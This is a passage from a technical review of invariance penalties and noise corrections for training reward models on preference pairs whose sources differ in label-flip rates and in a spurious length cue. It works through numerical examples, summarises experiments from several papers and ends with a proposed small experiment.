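*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tried a version of this correction on its linear tasks, subtracting the variance of the target Y in each domain, and reported that it did not work. When the noise in the target differed between domains, the subtraction reduced the error in the weights on effects from 19.15 to 1.04 but raised the error in the weights on causes from 0.04 to 0.77. When only the noise in the effects differed, plain V-REx had almost no error, and the subtraction raised both errors to around 1.

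The paper gives no reason, but its linear model suggests one. The variance of Y is the risk of a model that always predicts the mean, so subtracting it gives that useless model a corrected risk of zero in every domain. The causal model's risk is only the noise V_Y, while the variance of Y is V₁ + V_Y, where V₁ is the part that the cause explains. The causal model's corrected risk is therefore −V₁, which differs between domains whenever the spread of the cause does. For preference pairs, subtracting the same baseline would leave the gaps in risk between sources unchanged, because a constant reward has a risk of 0.693 in every source.

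The developer can get a better floor by training a separate model on each source and measuring its risk on held-out pairs, but such a model will use any cue that works in its source. In the earlier example, the correct response wins 95% of pairs in both sources, the longer response wins 90% in A and 80% in B, and V-REx removes the length bonus. The floors are 0.119 in A and 0.160 in B, and A's is lower only because length is more predictive there. After the floors are subtracted, the model that ignores length has excess risks of 0.080 in A and 0.039 in B, while the pooled model, which includes the length bonus, has 0.004 and 0.003. The pooled model's excess risks are both lower and more nearly equal, so the corrected penalty no longer favors removing the length bonus.

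One way round this is to compute the floor from the model's own features. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*, start from a penalty on

R_e(head, features) − the lowest R_e that any head can reach on the same features,

summed over sources. A model without a length feature then gets a floor that doesn't use length. They go on to replace the shared head in the first term with one trained on all the other sources, and call the difference regret. It measures how much a source's own data would have improved the head. For a linear reward head on fixed features, each of these fits is an ordinary logistic regression.

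In the 95% example, regret is correctly zero for a representation that contains only correctness. In the quality-and-length example, regret gives the wrong result because the best quality bonus differs between the sources. A head trained on B has a regret of 0.116 on A, and a head trained on A has a regret of 0.154 on B. The best length bonus is the same in both sources, so length has no regret. Requiring zero regret is the IRM condition in another form, and flipped labels distort it in the same way. Floors from unrestricted models remove the penalty for both noise and spurious cues, whereas floors from the model's own features remove it for neither.

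### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the developer knows the flip rate, it is possible to undo the average effect of the flips on the loss itself. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive such a loss for direct preference optimisation and note that the approach extends to reward models. Write ℓ(Δ) for the Bradley–Terry loss. Their corrected loss, rDPO, is

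((1 − ε)·ℓ(Δ) − ε·ℓ(−Δ)) / (1 − 2ε).

Since ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, this simplifies to ℓ(Δ) − Δ·ε/(1 − 2ε). Its average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label.

If the quality model's margins have size M, its corrected risk is log(1 + exp(−M)) in both sources, so its V-REx penalty is zero for any M. The length model's corrected risk has an extra term, M times the share of pairs in which the better response is shorter. That share is 31.25% in A and 12.5% in B, so its risks differ by 0.1875M. With the correction, V-REx ranks the two models correctly. IRMv1 does too, once the quality model's margins have grown to suit the corrected labels, which are perfectly predictable. The only length bonus that suits both sources is zero.

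The flip rates must be specific to each source. If the developer used the average rate of 0.2 for both sources, the gap between the quality model's risks would grow from 0.2M to 0.33M, while the length model's risks would stay equal. Label smoothing, which Chowdhury and colleagues discuss as the "conservative" loss, replaces ℓ(Δ) with (1 − ε)·ℓ(Δ) + ε·ℓ(−Δ). It also widens the gap, to 0.24M, even with the right rate for each source.

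The correction also makes the risks harder to measure. For the quality model, it increases the difference between the two possible losses on a pair from M to M/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5M in source B. Estimating B's risk to the same precision therefore takes 6.25 times as many pairs as it would without the correction. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound also grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε). With 64 pairs from each source in a batch, sampling noise alone gives the quality model an expected V-REx penalty of 0.011. The length model's expected penalty is 0.006, including the real gap between its risks. V-REx would still favour the length model unless the developer subtracted the noise or used more than about 160 pairs per source.

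Memorisation also becomes more dangerous, because the corrected loss has no lower limit, whereas the ordinary loss cannot fall below zero. A recorded preference in B that the model fits with a margin of 10 contributes about −7.5, whether or not the annotator's label was flipped. Training for only one pass or limiting the size of the rewards would probably be necessary.

Fishr gets worse. A pair's two possible gradients for the quality weight are 1 apart under the ordinary loss and 1/(1 − 2ε) apart under the corrected one. The variance is then

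ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)²,

which is 0.14 in A and 1.31 in B, compared with 0.09 and 0.21 before. The correction makes the average gradient right by making individual gradients noisier, and Fishr compares their noise. Multiplying each source's corrected loss by 1 − 2ε would bring the variances back to 0.09 and 0.21, but no lower, and it would make the risks unequal again.

### A separate temperature for each source

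IRMv1 penalises the quality model because its rewards are too small for A and too large for B. A developer could give each source its own scale (inverse temperature) c_e and train on log(1 + exp(−c_e·Δ)). With margins of 1.39, the best scales are 1.58 for A and 0.61 for B. At these scales, the slope that IRMv1 measures is zero in both sources.

This correction also removes the penalty for relying on a spurious cue, because the slope is zero for every reward model if c_e minimises the risk in source e. In the first length example, where the longer response wins 80% of pairs in A and 50% in B, B's scale would go to zero and the length bonus would have no IRMv1 penalty. To keep the penalty, the developer would have to set the temperatures from other evidence about the annotators, or at least keep the fitted temperatures within a narrow range.

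V-REx still penalises the quality model, because a temperature cannot make noisy labels predictable. With the best scales, each risk equals its floor, and the gap between the risks is 0.286 instead of 0.277.

The table compares the penalties for the two models, with margins of 1.39 for quality and 0.62 for length before any rescaling.

| Remedy | V-REx, quality | V-REx, length | Fishr, quality | Fishr, length |
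|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0192 | 0 | 0.0070 | 0.0031 |
| Fixed floors subtracted | 0.00002 | 0.0204 | 0.0070 | 0.0031 |
| Loss corrected for each source's flip rate | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Separate temperatures | 0.0204 | 0 | 0.0109 | 0.0031 |

Fishr favours length in every row.

### Matching a correlation instead of a risk

ICorr, which Jin and colleagues propose for noisy domains, drops the comparison of risks altogether. For a model output f and a label y, it computes

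ρ_e = E_e[(f − E_e[f])·y]

in each source and penalises the variance of ρ_e across sources. They call ρ_e a correlation, but it is a covariance, since they don't divide by the standard deviations.

The method assumes that noise affects the inputs and is independent of the label, as when snow hides part of a dog in a photograph. Such noise makes the label harder to predict, so even the best invariant predictor has different risks in different domains. But it does not change the covariance between that predictor's output and the label. The paper proves that the best invariant predictor in its linear model must have equal covariances across domains, but it does not prove that this condition is sufficient.

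Suppose we present the two responses in each preference pair in random order. Let y be 1 if the first one wins and −1 otherwise, and let f be the first reward minus the second. Then f has mean zero and f·y is the pair margin, so the formula for ρ_e simplifies to the average margin in source e.

The Bradley–Terry loss on a pair with reward margin Δ equals the average of its losses under the two possible labels, minus Δ/2. V-REx compares the average loss across sources, which includes both parts, while ICorr compares only the average of Δ. Suppose noise in the responses' features in one source moves a margin of 2 up or down by 1 with equal probability. The average margin is still 2, but the average loss rises from 0.127 to 0.181. V-REx would penalize the resulting difference in loss between sources, while ICorr would not.

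ICorr does not correct for flipped labels, because flips depend on the true label by construction. In the quality-and-length example, the average margin of the quality model is (1 − 2ε)M, or 1.11 in A and 0.55 in B, while the length model has the same average margin in both sources. ICorr therefore favours length, and its penalty on the quality model, 0.077, is exactly four times that of V-REx. Known flip rates would fix this, since dividing each average margin by 1 − 2ε gives the quality model M in both sources. ICorr also penalises the correct reward model when one source has closer calls than the other. When true margins are 3 in one source and 0.5 in another, that model has average margins of 2.72 and 0.12.

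The experiments test input noise, which suits the method. Jin and colleagues trained on two Colored MNIST domains and added Gaussian noise to the images in one. The table gives mean accuracy on noise-free test images over 100 runs.

| Method | No added noise | Noise variance 0.5 | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 27.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 36.9% | 31.2% |
| V-REx | 69.0% | 43.2% | 33.0% |
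| Fishr | 69.1% | 37.0% | 27.0% |
| ICorr | 68.3% | 53.7% | 44.2% |

ICorr loses the least accuracy, but guessing would give 50%, and its individual runs in the middle column ranged from 27% to 69%. On PACS and VLCS, two collections of photographs and drawings, with small added noise, ICorr averaged 89.5% and 80.4% accuracy, compared with 87.0% and 78.0% for pooled training. Both comparisons used data from the test domain to decide when to stop training.

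### What the labels reveal about flips

Floors, corrected losses and fixed temperatures all need an estimate of how noisy each source is. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Tuning a separate rate for each of four sources this way, with five candidate rates per source, would mean testing 625 combinations.

Reading the rate off the recorded preferences is harder than it looks. If the true reward difference is Δ, the better response wins with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(Δ). Near Δ = 0 this is approximately

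1/2 + (1 − 2ε)·Δ/4.

Multiplying all rewards by k changes this to 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)·k·Δ/4, so we can estimate only the product (1 − 2ε)k from close pairs. A source with many flips and large reward differences therefore looks like one with no flips and small differences. For example, the better response wins 54.9% of the time with ε = 0.3 and a true difference of 0.5, and 55.0% of the time with no flips and a difference of 0.2. Distinguishing these two cases from such pairs would take hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

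Clear pairs can distinguish label flips from smaller rewards. With a flip rate of ε = 0.3, the better response wins 69% of the time at a true reward difference of 4, and it never wins more than 70%, however clear the pair. Without flips, and with rewards 0.4 times as large, it would win 83% of the same pairs. This assumes that annotators flip clear and close pairs at the same rate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* makes the complementary point that clear comparisons determine the direction of the reward, but only close ones carry information about its scale, and a flipped label on a close pair is indistinguishable from ordinary disagreement.

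Identifying individual flips is even harder. The paper shows that, if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even a judge who knew the true rewards would be wrong about whether it was flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(|Δ|)), where Δ is the pair's reward difference. That probability is 12% when |Δ| is 2 and 38% when it is 0.5. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires reward differences of about log n, or 9.2 for 10,000 pairs.

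Repeated annotation provides information that a single label lacks. If every pair has a clearly better response, two independent annotators agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², which is 82% at a flip rate of 0.1 and 58% at 0.3. But two annotators who never flip a label also agree 58% of the time when the true reward difference is 0.85. More labels per pair help distinguish flips from close calls, because flips limit agreement even on the clearest pairs, where annotators would otherwise almost always agree.

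A more direct method would be to mix in test pairs with a known answer, such as a working program and a broken one. With 500 of them, a flip rate of 0.3 can be estimated with a standard error of about 0.02. An error that size leaves a gap of about 0.05M between the quality model's corrected risks, compared with 0.2M without correction. However, annotators may be more careful on obvious test pairs than on the rest, and developers can rarely go back to the people who labelled an old dataset.

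### Estimating reliability during training

Where neither test pairs nor repeated labels exist, a developer can estimate reliability and rewards together. Crowd-BT, a ranking model from 2013, gave each annotator a reliability and fitted it jointly with the scores of the items compared. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, bring the idea to language models. Each annotator k has a reliability η_k, the probability that a recorded label is unflipped, so η_k plays the role of 1 − ε. The method alternates between two steps:

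- For each pair, it computes the probability that the label is correct. If the model gives the recorded label probability p, this is w = pη_k / (pη_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)).
- It then trains on w·ℓ(Δ) + (1 − w)·ℓ(−Δ) and sets η_k to the average of w over that annotator's labels.

Suppose the model ranks a pair opposite to its recorded label, by a margin of 2. The label gets a weight of 0.55 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, and 0.24 if it is 0.7. A developer who doesn't know which annotator labeled each pair could use one reliability value for each source.

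Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. That assumption fixes the scale of the probabilities, which the labels alone do not. In the quality-and-length example, the recorded labels give (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1) = 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, where ε is the flip rate and p is the probability that a quality model gives the better response. Flip rates of 0.1 and 0.3 fit these values with p = 1, and flip rates of 0 and 0.25 fit them equally well with p = 0.9.

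This ambiguity is harmless for V-REx, because equalising the quality model's risks requires only the ratio of 1 − 2ε between the sources. With rates of 0 and 0.25, the quality model's corrected risks are still equal, while the length model's differ by 0.15M.

A worse ambiguity is which feature to treat as the truth. In the first length example, a model whose only feature is length would fit A's labels well and predict B's no better than chance. Joint estimation would then assign B a flip rate of one half and give it no weight, even though B's labels are the evidence that length is spurious. Errors in the reward model carry over into reliability estimates made from it, which is a reason to prefer test pairs.

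RE-PO improved direct preference optimisation on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges responses. The length-controlled win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. These runs treated the whole dataset as the work of one annotator. On MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each of 227 annotators, the gains were 3.0 and 4.4 points. The 35.5% win rate for Mistral depends heavily on the initial reliability, which was 0.9. Starting from 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave about 31%.

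Cao and colleagues also gave two simulated annotators copies of the same dataset and added noise to one copy. The estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones. Both copies contained the same prompts and responses, so any difference in a cue between the annotators came from the noise. The test therefore doesn't cover cases where reliability and a spurious feature are confused.

Other methods estimate noise pair by pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, a pair with an estimated flip rate of 0.5 has no influence on training. Above 0.5, the method can reverse the update if the model is uncertain. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means the label is fully trusted and 0 means it is reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label.

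The paper tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, some with labels flipped at random. The table shows how often a judge preferred the resulting model to one trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation without added flips. PLC-DPO is another method that adjusts each pair's loss according to its margin.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
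|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, true flip rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weights | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Even with the exact flip rate, rDPO recovered only part of the loss. Reliability weights did better, although they flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the unflipped ones. They also scored 52.8% with no added flips, so some of the benefit may come from giving less weight to any pair whose label the model considers improbable. This is a risk for a penalty that compares sources, because if a cue such as length dominates the model early in training, those pairs are the ones that contradict the cue. The paper's theory requires the initial model to point in the right direction, and flips that depend on the features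 of a pair can violate that condition even when they are a minority.

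## What have experiments with these penalties shown?

There seems to be no published comparison of V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr on a language reward model, though one could be in the appendix of a paper on another topic. The nearest evidence comes from recommender systems, which also learn from pairs.

### Shopping records as preference pairs

Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RMBRec*, train a recommender on records from online shops. Each training example contains a user, an item the user chose and an item the user did not. The loss is −log σ of the difference between the two items' scores, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with scores in place of rewards. However, the "rejected" item is one the user never interacted with, so nobody compared the two items directly.

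Each type of behaviour, such as viewing an item, adding it to the cart or buying it, is one source, and the aim is to predict purchases. The table shows how often a user's held-out purchase appeared among the top ten recommendations.

| Penalty | Taobao | TMall | Beibei |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.21% | 13.60% | 8.71% |
| IRMv1 | 14.56% | 14.11% | 9.13% |
| IRMv2 | 13.89% | 13.04% | 9.02% |
| V-REx | 14.62% | 15.49% | 9.24% |

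V-REx comes first on all three datasets, but only its lead on TMall is large. On Taobao, it leads IRMv1 by 0.06 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.16 points for a hit rate of 14.6% among 48,749 users. The names in the table are confusing because Arjovsky and colleagues' IRMv1, which keeps the dummy scale fixed at 1, matches Cai and colleagues' formula for IRMv2. Cai and colleagues' IRMv1 also trains the predictor. The weaker of the two IRM rows may therefore be the one that matches IRMv1 as defined here.

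The first row doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either. The main loss covers only purchases, and the pairs from views and carts enter the objective only through the penalty. Removing the penalty therefore removes those pairs' losses too, so some of the gain could come from training on more pairs. The paper doesn't report tuning each penalty separately.

TMall also contains cart data, which does more harm than a penalty can repair. There are only 1,996 cart records, compared with 1.8 million views, and almost none of them match a purchase, but V-REx gives the cart risk the same weight as the view risk. When Cai and colleagues dropped the cart data, the hit rate rose from 15.49% to 18.95%, a bigger improvement than any penalty had produced.

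An earlier recommender study, *User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea of IRM to similar data. It starts from the IRMv1 formula but replaces the squared slope with a binary cross-entropy loss on single items. This loss measures how well a user profile learned from one behaviour predicts the same user's choices in every other behaviour. Only the final recommendation step uses pairs.

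Removing this cross-prediction loss lowered the hit rate from 14.34% to 13.11% on Tmall, from 13.28% to 13.02% on Taobao and from 8.35% to 6.53% on a set of film ratings. These results support sharing information between behaviours, but they provide little evidence about IRMv1, because the loss does not measure whether one scale is optimal in every source. Yan and colleagues also create extra sources by merging existing ones, so the strength of the cue in each new source stays within the range of the originals.

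Both studies train on the behaviour they later test, so neither shows what happens in a new source where a cue reverses. Neither includes Fishr.

### A preference loss with inferred sources

In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to recommend items. DPO's loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss, with a response's reward proportional to the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to that under the starting model. They found that DPO made the model favour popular items more, and they designed CausalDPO to prevent this.

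CausalDPO clusters the examples by the language model's internal representations and treats each cluster as a source, instead of using records of where the data came from. It then penalises differences between clusters in the distribution of the model's outputs for preferred responses, measured by maximum mean discrepancy.

That penalty differs from the three considered here, but with known sources it would also be vulnerable to uneven label noise. In the quality-and-length example, the scores of recorded winners have the same distribution in A and B under the length model but not under the quality model.

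The next table gives the share of cases in which the correct item was among the top ten. The MovieLens test uses each user's latest ratings, and the Book-Crossing test simulates users who have seen every book.

| Training | MovieLens | Book-Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.55% | 0.52% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.43% | 0.19% |
| Fine-tuning, then CausalDPO | 0.61% | 0.64% |

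CausalDPO more than tripled DPO's hit rate on Book-Crossing. But DPO had made the fine-tuned model worse, and between two thirds and three quarters of CausalDPO's gain only makes up for that damage. The same penalty also raised the hit rates of three other preference losses on both datasets, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to DPO. Each pass through the data took about 20% longer. The experiments compare CausalDPO with other recommenders and preference losses, but don't show whether V-REx or IRMv1 would have done as well on the same clusters.

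### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) treat each expert or group of experts as a source. They argue that a reward learned from pooled demonstrations reflects the experts' personal habits as well as their shared goal, and they add the IRMv1 penalty to prevent this.

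Their first test uses a small grid in which three groups of experts take different routes to the same corner. The largest group supplied at least 40 times as many demonstrations as the smallest. Without the penalty, the learned reward overfitted to the demonstrations and partly failed to guide an agent to the goal. With the penalty, it reflected all the routes. Some of this improvement may come from weighting the groups equally rather than from the penalty itself, because the penalised objective averages the loss within each group before summing across groups, whereas the baseline pools all the demonstrations. The example with 75,000 and 5,000 preference pairs shows the same effect of equal weighting.

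The second test uses five simulated robots that learn to move. A classifier is trained with a logistic loss to distinguish an expert's moves from those of a policy in training, and its output becomes the reward. Each label applies to a single move, so a bias term does not cancel as it does in a pairwise comparison. Ovinnikov and colleagues then changed physical properties such as body mass and friction, and trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, much as RLHF trains a policy on a reward model.

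With all three reward-learning algorithms, policies trained on the penalised rewards earned more true reward than those trained on unpenalised ones. When the experimenters varied the size of the change in body mass, the penalty helped in three of the five tasks and did no harm in the other two. They reported results for the best penalty weights for each task, chosen from a range of 0.1 to 100, so the penalised method had several chances to do well and the unpenalised method had only one.

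*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses groups at a later stage, when a language model (the policy) is trained against a fixed reward model. The method sorts the data into groups on which the policy's performance differs as much as possible, then trains the policy to do well on the harder group. It also lets the policy move further from the starting model on hard data than on easy data. They report more stable training and better generalisation. But a policy can have consistent rewards across groups and still write overlong answers if the reward model favours length in all of them.

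### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) test IRMv1 directly against a length cue in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, though on text classification, which lacks pairs. They train a linear classifier on the frozen features of DistilBERT, a small language model. Pooled training and IRMv1 adjust the same weights. The two training sources are the same size, so pooled training weights them equally and provides a control that the recommender studies lack.

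In two of the nine experiments, the misleading cue is text length. Among film plots, romances tend to have long descriptions and thrillers short ones. Among news texts, each of four topics has its own typical range of lengths. The pattern holds for 70% of texts in one source, 90% in the other, and none in the final test.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy when length misleads |
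|---|---|---|
| Film plots, pooled training | 79.4% | 20.9% |
| Film plots, IRMv1 | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| News, pooled training | 92.6% | 75.6% |
| News, IRMv1 | 88.1% | 83.6% |

Across all nine experiments, IRMv1 gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the cue misled and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data. It also did well with a naturally occurring cue, gender, which predicts profession in short biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that the strength of this link differed between sources. On biographies that broke the link, IRMv1 raised average accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%.

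They chose the penalty weight using accuracy on the reversed data, which a developer wouldn't have. The choice hardly mattered for film plots. With 20% of training labels flipped, the four weights they tried gave accuracies between 62.5% and 69.1%, compared with 20.0% for pooled training.

In the tuning results, however, pooled training beat IRMv1 at every penalty weight when a hidden common cause linked the cue to the label. This held for all 12 combinations of dataset and noise level. Yet the accompanying text states that IRMv1 was consistently better, and the paper's main results have it ahead on all three datasets. The evidence on this type of cue is therefore hard to interpret.

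Label noise made pooled training rely more on length. In the tuning runs for film plots, its accuracy on misleading texts fell from 54.2% with no labels flipped to 12.6% with 25% flipped, while that of IRMv1 at a penalty weight of 100 fell only from 70.7% to 68.5%. This fits Qiao and Low's argument that noise favours spurious cues, but it is more favourable to IRMv1 than their experiments on real images were. Both sources had the same flip rate, so the result doesn't cover cases where uneven noise makes length look stable.

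A heavy penalty can also overcorrect for a misleading cue. In another test, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted one actor's name mostly into positive film reviews and another's mostly into negative ones. At a penalty weight of 100, IRMv1 raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on untouched reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. With this penalty, inserting the misleading name into positive reviews increased accuracy by 5.1 points, so the classifier had partly learned to use the cue in reverse. The average effect over positive and negative reviews was small and positive, so that average alone would have hidden the reversal.

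The experimenters built all these sources to differ in the strength of one cue. Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier work by Dranker and others found limited benefits from IRM when the sources were ordinary genres of text, and better results when the sources differed in a known bias. The sources in preference datasets look more like ordinary genres. Developers chose them to cover different subjects, so any useful difference in a length cue is accidental.

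### How the choice of settings decides the result

Results on image benchmarks raised a similar doubt several years earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, which compares methods under the same tuning procedure and gives each the same number of randomly drawn hyperparameter settings. The table gives average accuracy in domains not used for training, first over seven image datasets and then for Colored MNIST alone. Ramé and colleagues later added the figures for Fishr.

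| Method | All datasets, settings chosen on training domains | All datasets, settings chosen on test domain | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 66.6% | 68.7% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| IRMv1 | 65.4% | 66.9% | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 68.2% | 51.8% | 67.0% |
| Fishr | 67.1% | 70.8% | 52.0% | 68.8% |

When settings are chosen using the training domains, Fishr scores half a point higher than pooled training, while V-REx and IRMv1 score lower than pooled training. With settings chosen this way, all four methods score about 52% on Colored MNIST, where the penalties have their best-known successes. Choosing settings on the test domain instead raises Colored MNIST scores by 15 to 17 points for the penalties, but only about 6 for pooled training.

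A model that ignores a useful but unreliable cue does worse on data where the cue still works. IRMv1, for instance, lost almost eight points on familiar film plots. Validation on such data therefore favours a small penalty weight λ, or a run in which the penalty failed. Choosing λ for a reward model by accuracy on held-out pairs from the same sources as the training data would have the same problem. A few hundred pairs in which the longer response is worse would probably be more useful for tuning than many thousands of ordinary pairs.

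### A small experiment on reward models

An experiment comparing the penalties on preference data could be small. It could start from mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, so that the better response is known. A language model could write a short and a long version of each solution, and someone would need to check that each version was still correct or incorrect like the original. The experimenter could then choose which response in each pair is longer, how many pairs go into each source and how many labels to flip.

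Four conditions would cover the main predictions.

| Condition | Pairs in A and B | Flip rates in A and B | Better response is longer in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different length cue | 10,000 and 10,000 | 0 and 0 | 80% and 50% |
| Different sizes too | 18,750 and 1,250 | 0 and 0 | 80% and 50% |
| Same noise | 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 80% and 50% |
| Different noise | 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 68.75% and 87.5% |

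The design includes label noise partly because a model that easily recognises correct solutions gains little from using length when the labels are clean. For the same reason, Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 20% of labels before inserting some of their cues. The last condition repeats the quality-and-length example, so a heavy penalty should favour length there.

The experiment needs four arms: V-REx, IRMv1, Fishr and a control with λ = 0. All should minimise the mean of the two source risks and draw the same number of pairs from each source. With 12 settings per arm and three repeats, the experiment needs 576 training runs across the four conditions. This is feasible if the language model stays frozen and only a linear reward head is trained. The control should use its 12 settings to vary the learning rate and weight decay, so it gets as much tuning as the other arms. The penalties need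 separate ranges of λ because a weight that suits V-REx can be far too small for Fishr.

The step at which the penalty starts also belongs among the settings, because starting IRMv1 too early could make it look worse than it is. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) compares IRMv1 and V-REx in theory by expanding each penalty around a model that does not yet use a feature. Preference pairs suit this analysis because a constant reward has the same risk in every source. In the earlier example where the correct response wins 90% of pairs in A and 70% in B, the IRMv1 penalty on a small correctness bonus is about ten times the V-REx penalty. The V-REx penalty depends on how much the feature's usefulness differs between sources, while IRMv1 at first penalizes any useful feature, even one that helps equally in every source.

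The main measure should be accuracy on new pairs with clean labels in which the better response is shorter. With 2,000 such pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Another 2,000 pairs in which the better response is longer would show whether the model has overshot and learned to prefer short answers. Such a model would do better on the first set, while one that ignores length should do about equally well on both. Accuracy is more informative than loss because a penalty can change the loss just by shrinking the rewards.

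The experimenter should choose the settings twice, once on held-out pairs from A and B and once on a small separate set of pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. If a penalty beats the control only with settings chosen on the small set, developers who don't have such a set shouldn't expect the penalty to help them.

The first condition should favour all three penalties, so there would be little reason to test a penalty further if it fails there. One that succeeds would still need to be tested in an experiment that trains the whole language model. Fishr could change the features only in that kind of experiment.
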